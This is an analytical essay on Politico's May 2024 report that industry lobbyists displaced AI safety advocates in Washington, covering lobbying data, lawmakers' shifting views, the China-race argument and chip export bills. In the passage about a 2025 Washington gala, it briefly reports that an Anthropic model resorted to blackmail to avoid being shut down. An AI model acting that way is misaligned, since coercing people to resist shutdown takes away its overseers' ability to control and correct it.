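# Politico's May 2024 report that industry lobbyists had overtaken AI safety advocates in Washington

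## What Politico reported in May 2024

In May 2024 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that industry lobbyists were displacing AI safety advocates in Washington. These advocates want rules against severe harms from advanced AI, including loss of human control. A loose campaign led by IBM and Meta was telling Congress that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would let China take the lead from the United States. Bordelon wrote that key lawmakers had already backed away from some of their warnings.

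This section quotes the Politico article secondhand. Most of the quotations appeared that month in Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, or in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35*. Those not attributed to either newsletter come from a longer extract that readers posted online.

### Models, licences and lobbyists

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so proposals usually use a proxy. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) suggested a threshold based on general capability or, more simply, on computing power, such as the amount $1 billion would then buy. Muehlhauser worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the AI safety advocacy, but he offered the list as his own opinion.

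Licensing requires developers to get government permission to build or release a frontier model. Muehlhauser wanted one licence for developing such models and another for assembling the large chip clusters that train them, so that officials could see who was building what. In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, also proposed licensing in their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. According to a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, the first of the proposed law's five pillars was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

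Preemption means that federal law overrides state laws, and companies that dislike a patchwork of state rules tend to favour it. Lobbying disclosure is the federal requirement that lobbyists file regular reports on their clients, issues and money. A company's in-house figure combines spending on all its issues, so Transformer, in *Meet Meta's AI lobbying army*, could tie only $315,000 of Meta's $7.64 million for early 2024 to outside firms working on AI and had to guess at the rest. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

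### The safety network and its critics

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good and that was a main source of early funding for AI safety policy work. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by two of its leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, traces its work on the subject to 2015, when few other donors were interested. In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would bring changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution within twenty years. Nobody knew which policies would help, so it funded research, new institutions and people.

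Open Philanthropy announced a first class of 15 technology policy fellows, all working on AI or biosecurity, who would work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in Washington. The programme then became a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described how the fellowship works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy works, then talk to possible hosts until they find a match. Horizon pays for a year or two of full-time work, at a base salary of $105,000 for most. Open Philanthropy put almost $3 million into the 2022 class. It was also the main funder of CSET, and it gave the RAND Corporation, an influential think tank, $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and another $10 million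 in May for biosecurity, according to the Politico reporting quoted in Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023).

Bordelon had done that reporting too, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, seven months before the article on industry lobbyists. Bordelon counted more than a dozen fellows funded by Open Philanthropy and tied them to a network that pressed Washington to consider long-term risks. Lazzaro (2023) relayed the details in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's inquiry into AI rules, and each of his three lieutenants on the subject, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Blumenthal, who backed licensing,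 and his fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and on two committees involved in AI rules. These placements were legal because a 1970 statute lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people on loan to the government.

Critics made two charges, which are often run together. The first was that talk of distant catastrophe would distract Congress from making rules on the harms AI was already causing, rules that would hurt tech firms now. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, asked what the catastrophic claims were based on and how likely they were to come true. The second charge was self-interest. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, Muehlhauser sat on the board of Anthropic, another leading developer, and a licence is easier to get for a company that already has lawyers and money.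 Venkatasubramanian thought limits on who may do "risky" AI work would favour the leading companies. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum quoted both of his points, with some irritation, in the thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*.

In a reply to Politico included in the same thread, Levine of Open Philanthropy wrote that rules for frontier models would impose costs on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that this would help start-ups and independent researchers, whose less dangerous systems would fall outside the rules. That holds only if the threshold stays high and the small firms stay below it. In the Chronicle interview, Zwetsloot said on Horizon's behalf that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off", that Horizon took no policy positions, that fellows and hosts set their own agendas, and that Horizon would refuse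 money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. The criticism continued in 2025, when Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. However, the Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, which does not look like a partisan operation.

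Zwetsloot's answer covers what Horizon tells its fellows, but not who applies or which subjects a donor chooses to staff. The critics were right about priorities, and the funder agrees with them. Berger and Oehlsen write that they focus on worst-case risks and often find rules aimed at smaller harms too restrictive. The claim that this focus helped the tech companies is harder to support. Muehlhauser's twelve ideas include independent audits, liability for physical and financial harm, mandatory incident reports and an off switch for large computing clusters. An industry would be unlikely to seek all these measures for itself, and the campaign Bordelon described the following May suggests that much of the industry did not want them.

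### What the May 2024 article claimed

The article makes four claims, about who was lobbying, what they argued, who lost influence and what changed in Congress. Some could be true even if others are false.

Bordelon reported that IBM and Meta led the coalition, which also included the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch and several smaller AI start-ups. Transformer's summary added Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. It also cited the article's report that IBM had ten full-time lobbyists working against "AI licensing or closed-source mandates", meaning government permits and rules that would stop developers from releasing their models for anyone to download. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter quoted the article's figure for the whole effort, "tens of millions of dollars", and both newsletters repeated that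 Nvidia's lobbyists were disparaging a think tank's proposal for controls built into chips.

This is the easiest of the four claims to check, since much of the activity leaves a paper trail, but it needs two qualifications. "Loosely coordinated" is the article's phrase, and companies that each stand to lose from licensing would take the same message to the same offices even if they never spoke to one another. Describing the two sides as "industry against safety" is also a little too simple, because OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly called for regulation, though the Center for AI Safety also cited Time magazine's report that in closed meetings they tended to argue for permissive or voluntary rules.

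The coalition made two arguments. The first, that AI is less an existential danger than a business opportunity, denies the premise of the safety case. The second, that strict rules would give China the lead, is compatible with that premise, because even if the danger is real, American rules would still be a mistake if they slowed only Americans. A lawmaker could reject the first argument and accept the second, which makes the China argument useful with lawmakers who already worry about AI's dangers. In a passage that the Center for AI Safety quoted, the article said the lobbyists wanted Congress to "worry about China instead".

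According to the article, the safety advocates had lost, and the source it quoted on this was from the winning side. Christopher Padilla, IBM's chief lobbyist, told Bordelon that his people had outmanoeuvred the "AI safety" lobby, which had fewer ties in the capital and knew less about how it worked. The Center for AI Safety reprinted the remark and disclosed that its own sister organisation lobbies for AI safety measures. Padilla may well have been right, but lobbyists are paid to be effective and rarely tell reporters that they aren't. His description of a poorly connected lobby is also hard to reconcile with Bordelon's headline the previous October, which said that a network "took over Washington". The October headline was probably too strong, since a fellow in a Senate office, at least by Zwetsloot's account, takes direction from the senator, unlike IBM's ten lobbyists, who work for the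 company.

### Lieu, Obernolte and Young

The remaining claim is that lawmakers had softened. The evidence quoted for it comes from interviews in which three members of Congress described their own views or those of their colleagues. The interviews don't measure influence, because they include no votes or amended bills and don't compare members IBM visited with members it didn't. They can still show whether people changed their positions if their earlier positions are known, and all three members have a record from 2023.

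Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chaired the House AI Task Force, showed the change in attitude most clearly. According to the article, he had been "freaked out" by frontier models a year earlier and had called for regulation. He now said that maybe people should be scared, but that before legislating he would need to know "what is the threat or the harm" that a law was meant to stop. The Center for AI Safety also quoted these remarks.

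Lieu's views changed less between 2023 and 2024 than they seem to have. Lieu (2023), in *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, worried about AI "left unchecked and unregulated". His examples were a self-driving Tesla that stopped in a San Francisco tunnel and caused a pile-up with nine injured, facial recognition that misidentifies people with darker skin, and algorithms that radicalise social media users. ChatGPT wrote his opening paragraph and mostly impressed him. He wanted an AI agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, but thought Congress would never create one from nothing, so he proposed a commission to study the question first. He was therefore already cautious about legislating. But the Center for AI Safety pointed out that Lieu had signed its Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.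 Compared with signing that statement, his 2024 request for a specific example of harm does look like a step back. In July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Artificial Intelligence* page, he was "still freaked out".

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the task force, told Bordelon in April 2024 that licences for frontier AI were "the wrong path" and that more of his colleagues were coming to think so. He said they had become more realistic, recognising that AI could do serious damage but that this did not include an army of evil robots taking over the world. The article introduced his remarks by mentioning that he had spent months talking with IBM and its allies, and a reader could easily conclude that those conversations had influenced his views.

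Obernolte is unlikely to have got his line about robots from the lobbyists. A Washington Post profile that the Press Herald reprinted, and that his office lists under 17 May 2023 in *In the News*, opens with the same line and says he had used it many times. By then he already opposed both a pause in development and handing the whole matter to a new bureaucracy, and he argued that Congress could not write protections before it understood what it was protecting people from. Lieu, who was working with him, asked nearly the same question in 2024. As chairman of the House task force, Obernolte kept using the line about robots, for instance in the Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI*, he contrasted a broad new licensing scheme with the existing American practice of leaving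 each sector to its own regulator. His account is therefore evidence that other lawmakers softened, but he did not soften himself, and he had wanted the others to for at least a year.

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, was one of Schumer's three lieutenants and had one of the Open Philanthropy fellows in his office. Transformer quoted his comment in the article that the more people learned about some of these models, the more comfortable they became that the government's steps so far were "by-and-large appropriate". He had expressed similar views before. The law firm Akin reported in *All Eyes on Senate AI Forums* (2023) that in August 2023 he expected no sweeping AI law and thought many existing laws only needed applying. That October, in Roll Call's *‘You want your senators to read books’* (2023), he repeated that existing law would handle most of the risks and that Congress would have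 to fill some gaps, but he insisted that AI-assisted design of new pathogens was "a genuine risk" that could kill millions or billions. On the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a member of the coalition, he said that after hearing from experts his Senate colleagues had generally accepted the need to regulate, with a "light touch".

One item that does not fit is IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems*, a short undated notice relaying another Politico report. It says Young and the Democrat Maria Cantwell were planning a bill to license the deployment of "advanced" AI models, which is close to the policy IBM's ten lobbyists were there to stop. If the plan came before the interview, Young moved further than his other statements suggest, and he is a better example for Bordelon than Obernolte is. If the plan was still active in May, Young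 was less comfortable than he sounded.

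## Whether lobbying explains the change

### The case that it does

Christopher Padilla attributed the change to IBM's lobbyists being better at the job than the safety advocates. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in his newsletter *AI #64* (2024), Padilla also told Bordelon that IBM and its allies mobilised because the advocates "were the biggest and loudest voices out there" and were "scaring a lot of people". The order of events fits his account, with alarm in 2023 followed by a countercampaign and then calmer lawmakers in the spring of 2024.

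An Associated Press story of September 2024, published by ABC News as *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, describes lobbyists bringing slides and briefing papers and spending much of their time explaining the technology. Craig Albright of The Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, called this education "the primary thing that we do". Lobbyists used it to argue that fears about AI were overblown and that the United States need not copy the European Union's AI Act. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who works on AI, said he constantly heard the warning about Europe and had yet to hear anyone defend the EU. Universities could not keep up, partly because they lack companies' computing power. Max Tegmark of MIT likened their position to explaining something to a neighbour in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

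The strongest form of the case is that lobbyists shaped what members of Congress learned about AI, because this requires no bribes or threats. A member who learns about AI mainly from the industry will probably end up asking the industry's questions. Lieu's request for a specific harm and Young's remark that people grow more comfortable as they learn more are what one would expect from such members. But the lawmakers and lobbyists who told the AP that the campaign had worked pointed to the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI, which is weak evidence because most bills don't move in most years.

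### What the lobbying counts measure

The growth in lobbying looks like harder evidence. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI rules, searched the House's disclosure database for clients that had lobbied on AI, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and related subjects. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024), gives totals of 1,552 lobbyists in 2022 and 3,410 in 2023. These totals count each lobbyist once per client, so a person who works for both Apple and Oracle counts twice. The 2023 total represents 2,136 people.

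Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 85% of the 2023 pairings, but technology firms for only about 20%. Advocacy and research organisations came second, with 425, ahead of banks and other financial firms. A disclosure shows that a client raised AI with the government, but not which side the client took. The total includes both a carmaker seeking an exemption for driverless vehicles and a safety group asking for licences. The figures therefore measure attention to AI and can't show how much of the lobbying opposed safety rules.

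The same problem affects later, larger counts. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Its search also included data centres, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier series. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51 of these lobbyists, ten more than IBM. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but their data show only that about a quarter of federal lobbyists lobbied on AI, usually among many other issues.

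OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, gets smaller numbers than Public Citizen because it counts organisations. If a company goes from two AI lobbyists to twenty, the OpenSecrets total stays the same while Public Citizen's pairings rise by 18. OpenSecrets also used different search terms, "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands*. The Center for AI Safety quoted OpenSecrets figures of 158 organisations in 2022 and 451 in 2023. The AP gave 460 for 2023 and 462 for 2024, but its 2024 figure covered only part of the year. *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) reported a full-year count of 648.

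Lobbying spending is also a poor guide to who opposed what. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) put lobbying firms' income from AI work in 2025 at almost $130 million. That total excludes in-house lobbyists and can include fees for other subjects when a filing covers several. The keywords used to identify AI work include "robotics" and "smart glasses". Some of the money came from the AI companies' opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against them, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million, about as much as Nvidia did. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs a lobbying firm, told Bloomberg Government that "there is no such thing as an AI client" because AI now matters to every client.

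The counts show that business could reach far more offices than anyone else, but they don't fit Padilla's account well. The number of pairings more than doubled in 2023, when safety advocates were supposedly the most prominent voices in Washington. If higher counts directly meant more influence, industry would have been ahead throughout that period too.

### Whether the safety advocates had a lead to lose

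According to the article, "well-funded philanthropies" had dominated the AI debate for months. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought it had always been absurd to expect safety advocates to outspend companies with so much profit at stake. Mowshowitz thought it equally absurd to claim that the advocates had outspent the companies until a few months earlier, and both men are surely right about the spending.

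The Center for AI Policy, a small group that openly lobbied Congress for a strong safety law, is an example of direct advocacy at the time. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in a 2025 appeal for funds that it started in June 2023 with four volunteers with no political experience, many of whom left soon after the first professional hires that winter. It averaged about six full-time staff, who held half-hour meetings with congressional aides, put on expert briefings and hosted happy hours, much as industry lobbyists do. Green-Lowe was startled by how many aides had never heard that AI might pose catastrophic risks. If philanthropies dominated the debate, those aides had not heard their message. But Padilla's remark that the safety lobby knew less about Washington seems fair.

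Green-Lowe estimated that US AI governance had about 200 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates, or more than three researchers for every advocate. He worked from public websites and LinkedIn, left out his own staff and did not publish the list. The ratio suited his argument, since he was trying to persuade donors to move money from research to advocacy. He also excluded government employees, and therefore the fellows in congressional offices on whom Bordelon had based his October 2023 claim of a takeover.

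The appeal failed, and the Center for AI Policy closed in 2025. A former colleague of Green-Lowe's attributed this partly to the group's hiring mistakes and partly to funders who preferred research. The colleague very roughly estimated that less than 3% of AI safety money went to direct advocacy. The closure came too late to explain anything Bordelon saw in 2024, but it suggests that the "well-funded" part of the safety movement mostly did not lobby.

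The advocates did lead in attention in 2023, when they got members of Congress talking about extinction and licensing. That was an achievement for a movement with so few lobbyists, but it did not produce legislation. Blumenthal and Hawley never expanded their one-page framework into a bill, according to Green-Lowe, and his own group published its model law only in April 2024, a month before Bordelon's article. No licensing bill was close to passing, so industry had to outlast Congress's interest rather than defeat a bill.

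### How critics read the article

Some readers objected more to the tone than to the facts. One commenter on the extract posted online found it telling that Bordelon treated corporate lobbying as business as usual and philanthropy as weird and possibly nefarious. Mowshowitz made the same complaint at greater length. He did not blame Nvidia for lobbying in its own interest, but he wanted people to admit that it was a bigger force than the safety advocates. He also gave no weight to the lobbyists' claims of victory.

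The complaint about double standards is only partly fair. Mowshowitz wrote as if Bordelon had just discovered corporate lobbying, but Bordelon and Hailey Fuchs had written a Politico article in November 2023, cited by Cheng and Tanglis, about the "goldmine" that AI policy had become for lobbyists. A reporter might also reasonably find a donor who pays for staff inside a senator's office more newsworthy than a company that sends lobbyists there, because it is less familiar. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, made a similar complaint about safety supporters, objecting when they presented Nvidia's ordinary lobbying as a scandal. He thought a chipmaker could have honest reasons to resist what he called government-mandated backdoors.

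Safety groups use the industry's methods too. Varun Krovi, the chief lobbyist of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, praised education to the AP in nearly the same terms as Albright. He called it "incredibly powerful" and said it builds trust because the lobbyist isn't asking a member of Congress to support or oppose a bill. If he is right, the method favors whichever side has the most people using it.

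Another commenter thought the fight had three sides, rather than just industry and safety advocates. Companies that release their models openly accuse the closed labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, of seeking rules that would shut out competitors. The closed labs and the campaigners for a pause in AI development both accuse the open-model companies of helping bioterrorists. The pause campaigners also accuse the closed labs of hypocrisy.

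This split between open and closed developers affects how much credit the lobbyists deserve. Meta, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz belong to the open camp. Licensing is a bigger threat to developers that give their models away, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If the closed labs had lobbied hard for licensing, Congress would have heard from rich companies on both sides. According to Mowshowitz, Google and OpenAI expressed some openness to regulation but spent nothing to promote it. That left the safety advocates without a wealthy ally, so IBM and Meta faced weaker opposition than the headlines of 2023 suggested.

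### Other explanations for the change

Safety advocates had named the harms they wanted to prevent, but they could not give a credible figure for how likely any of them was. The Center for AI Policy's list included bioweapons, AI that rapidly improves itself and a gradual loss of human power, and Young was already talking about engineered pathogens in 2023. Even so, one commenter who was appalled by the lobbying conceded that the advocates had not been clear or convincing enough, and Lieu's question is consistent with the view that they had failed to say what harm they wanted to prevent.

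Another commenter guessed that fear of AI falls when people learn a little about the models and stop imagining them as human, then rises again among some who study the technical arguments. That would explain Young's remark, but it doesn't rule out the influence of lobbying, because lobbyists were doing much of the teaching in 2024.

Congress's general slowness is a better explanation for the lack of a law. Green-Lowe, who had his own group's record to defend, wrote that almost nothing passed the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024. His example of a failed bill is the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which he considered relatively uncontroversial. It would have spent $5 million to help laboratories that sell synthetic DNA check their customers. This considerably weakens the AP's measure of success. But Congress was slow in both years, so its slowness can't explain why members sounded less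 worried in the second.

The government's own actions can explain the change. During 2023 the leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and on 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of safety tests. A member of Congress who had wanted action in the spring of 2023 could now reasonably wait to see whether these steps worked. Young expressed this view when he told Bordelon that the steps already taken were appropriate.

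This explanation does not exclude lobbying. Cheng and Tanglis found that the number of lobbyists hired to approach the White House on AI rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth. The voluntary commitments may also have been a form of influence, since a company that writes its own safety practices gives officials a ready-made model for any later rule. President Trump cancelled the order in 2025. If the order had been holding back demands for a law, those demands should have returned, yet Tanglis and O'Grady found that Congress had still not regulated AI in any meaningful way by early 2026. This is weak evidence against the order as the main cause, because the president and Congress had also changed.

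### What would separate influence from coincidence

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. In the classic version, formalised by the economist George Stigler, established firms favour strict rules because the rules keep newcomers out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from AI may cause this kind of capture. Critics of the safety network made a similar charge in 2023.

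*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 expert interviews conducted in January and February 2024, a few months before Bordelon's article. The experts included a congressional staffer and a former one. Most feared that industry would get weak rules or none. They named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Agenda-setting included arguing that regulation would make America lose its race with China. Even so, most did not think industry had captured US AI policy.

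Wei and colleagues' definition of capture helps explain this caution. It requires both a policy that goes against the public interest and industry influence that caused the policy. People who disagree about licensing will disagree about the first condition, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that political influence is hard to measure. They count the voluntary commitments as agenda-setting, but note that self-regulation can often do good.

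Lobbying disclosures won't settle the second condition. They identify the chamber a lobbyist approached but not the member, and 3,314 of the 3,410 pairings in Public Citizen's data for 2023 included the Senate. A proper test would start with many members' dated positions from before the campaign, then use office calendars or aides' testimony to establish who met whom. If members changed their tone soon after the executive order, whether or not they had met lobbyists, the order is the likelier cause. Lobbying is the likelier cause if the change followed the meetings, or if wording from a company's briefing paper turned up in a draft bill. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for the dominant ideas about AI in six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, but tracing those ideas to a lobbyist would take other evidence.

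Comparing members of Congress who met the lobbyists with those who didn't would also mislead unless the comparison accounted for how lobbyists choose whom to meet. Lobbyists tend to spend time with members who already lean toward their position, as Obernolte did.

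## Whom the China argument served

### The argument step by step

The coalition's warning that strict rules would hand China the lead holds only if leadership in AI matters for national security, the rules slow American developers, and China keeps developing AI at full speed.

Few people in Washington dispute the premise about security. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said in July 2026 that the winner of the AI race would "determine the future of global military superiority", in a press release that WBIW published as *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). He was promoting a bill, and nobody can check his prediction. But on 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that each, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography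 that protects the internet. Any government would want its own companies to find such weaknesses before a rival does.

Whether rules slow American developers depends on the rule. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Transformer quoted in the week of Bordelon's article, thought that safety testing and disclosure for training runs costing over $100 million were trivial next to the price of the computing power. Green-Lowe estimated that complying with the Center for AI Policy's model law would cost the industry about $1 billion a year, or less than 1% of the industry's 2025 revenue, though he had every reason to prefer a low number. Delay also matters more than money in a race, so a licence that took six months to obtain would hurt a developer far more than an auditor's fee.

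Some versions of the argument add that strict rules would drive AI companies abroad. Green-Lowe thought this very unlikely. He argued that the big developers stay in Silicon Valley, Seattle and Manhattan even though moving a hundred miles could save them billions of dollars in rent, and that their engineers would not follow them to China. He cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had dismissed threats to leave as theatre. One of Green-Lowe's readers answered that the United States could lose out even if the companies stayed, because investors such as SoftBank could invest their billions in countries with lighter rules and Microsoft could build its next data centre there. Another reader replied that a company can escape American rules only by giving up its American customers, which none of the leading developers would do. The first reader responded that American companies could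 stay and still lose importance, and that cloud providers that found it too hard to train their own frontier models might offer those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

Green-Lowe conceded that a safety rule might be slightly inconvenient for American strategy, but he thought a lower risk of catastrophe was worth a little lost influence. That seems right for moderate rules, but it depends on how large each effect is, and nobody in the exchange had figures. His argument was stronger when he listed what someone truly worried about American influence would do, such as fix the visa system and pay for more officials to pursue chip smugglers.

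The premise that China would not slow down has the least evidence either way. The two governments held their first talks on AI in the same week as Bordelon's article, and both acknowledged that the technology carries risks. Transformer found the talks vague. It also cited the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who observed that the Foreign Ministry's North America bureau led the Chinese delegation, which suggested that Beijing saw the talks as a matter of relations with Washington rather than of technological risk. This mildly supports the premise. But Chinese developers want American chips, so the United States doesn't have to wait for China to slow down by choice. If Washington withholds the chips, American companies can accept some delay without falling behind. A lawmaker who takes the argument seriously may therefore oppose licences for IBM and support export controls on Nvidia.

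### Industry and the White House

By the middle of 2025, officials and companies were repeating the argument to one another. In *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*, Goldman (2025) describes attending a Washington expo run by a group that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chairs, and a gala sponsored by OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, among others. Goldman writes that winning the race with China was "front and center" at both. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the gala that the need to win was not open for discussion, and the lobbyists and policymakers applauded. Nobody at either event seemed worried that Anthropic's new model had resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. This is what we would expect to see if the China argument had displaced the safety debate, though an expo full of contractors does not represent Congress.

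The White House reached the same conclusion as the industry. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 cited a race with adversaries as a reason to replace state AI laws with one "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order extended the argument well beyond licensing, because many state laws require much less than a licence.

### Nvidia and the chip bills

Nvidia belonged to the coalition, but its position on China was awkward from the start. In 2024 its lobbyists were reportedly disparaging a proposal from the Center for a New American Security to mandate on-chip governance, meaning features built into a chip that let someone verify where it is or limit what it can do. A chip that reveals its location is a fairly obvious tool if the aim is to keep China behind.

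Members of Congress returned to the idea in May 2025 with the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify the location of advanced AI chips through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's own people in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not answer the magazine's questions. Even so, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require some foreign cloud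 customers to adopt software that can track its processors for American audits, which makes Foster's account easy to believe.

Banks's GAIN AI Act, which passed the Senate in 2025, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove it from that year's defence bill, and the final law left it out. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the act. Banks's office says the Commerce Department built the act's core principles into a January 2026 rule on the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, though the rule lets Nvidia sell H200s to China case by case.

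In July 2026 Banks got a stronger measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate committee's version of the next defence bill. It would ban exports of the most advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern" for 18 months. Before licensing weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sales would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised parties remote access. The House passed its version of the defence bill without these controls. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that by September Nvidia and its rival AMD were asking the administration to remove or soften the controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations.

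Then Huang resigned on 12 November over an affair with a woman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Many of the facts are still unclear, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. On the day he resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers take computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Shortly before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach three bills to the defence package.

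These are the OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of foreign chipmaking equipment to China. The OVERWATCH Act now also covers Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in data centres abroad, and it would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. As of 4 December, leaders had not released the combined text, so none of it was law. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected Trump to sign almost anything in the package because he wants the defence money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, expected some bargaining first but gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

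Nvidia came under pressure more because of a spy scandal and an election than because of the China argument itself. Banks had made much the same argument in 2025 and lost. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, said voters had punished his party for acting as a rubber stamp, and he wanted to know whether Lutnick had authorised the sales, according to ChinaTechNews' *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026). Nvidia also had less business in China to defend by then. It had stopped selling H200s under licence and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although older chips still earned it $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter.

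*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the power they draw, ended up in China. Congress has no agreed figure. If the paper's estimate is anywhere near correct, smuggling has probably done more for Chinese AI than a testing requirement for American developers would have.

### Chinese models in American companies

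Open-model companies such as Meta make their own version of the China argument, that releasing models for anyone to download spreads American technology and keeps the world from building on Chinese models. American businesses are adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, which The Record described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The chairmen, whose examples include Airbnb and DoorDash, call the trend a security risk that would take years to undo, and they want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

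The chairmen also want more American open models, so Meta's side has won them over on that point. If businesses are going to download models, the chairmen prefer American ones, but people in Beijing can download those too. The report also weakens the wider argument against regulation. Green-Lowe's reader had predicted that barriers to training American models would push American companies toward Chinese ones. The companies turned to Chinese models even without strict federal rules, though regulation might still make this worse.

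### Safety concerns as security policy

AI safety advocates wanted some of the chip rules before smuggling became the main reason for them. Muehlhauser's 2023 list of policy ideas included security features in advanced chips and a system for tracking where the chips go. The Chip Security Act would put part of that into law, with China as the justification.

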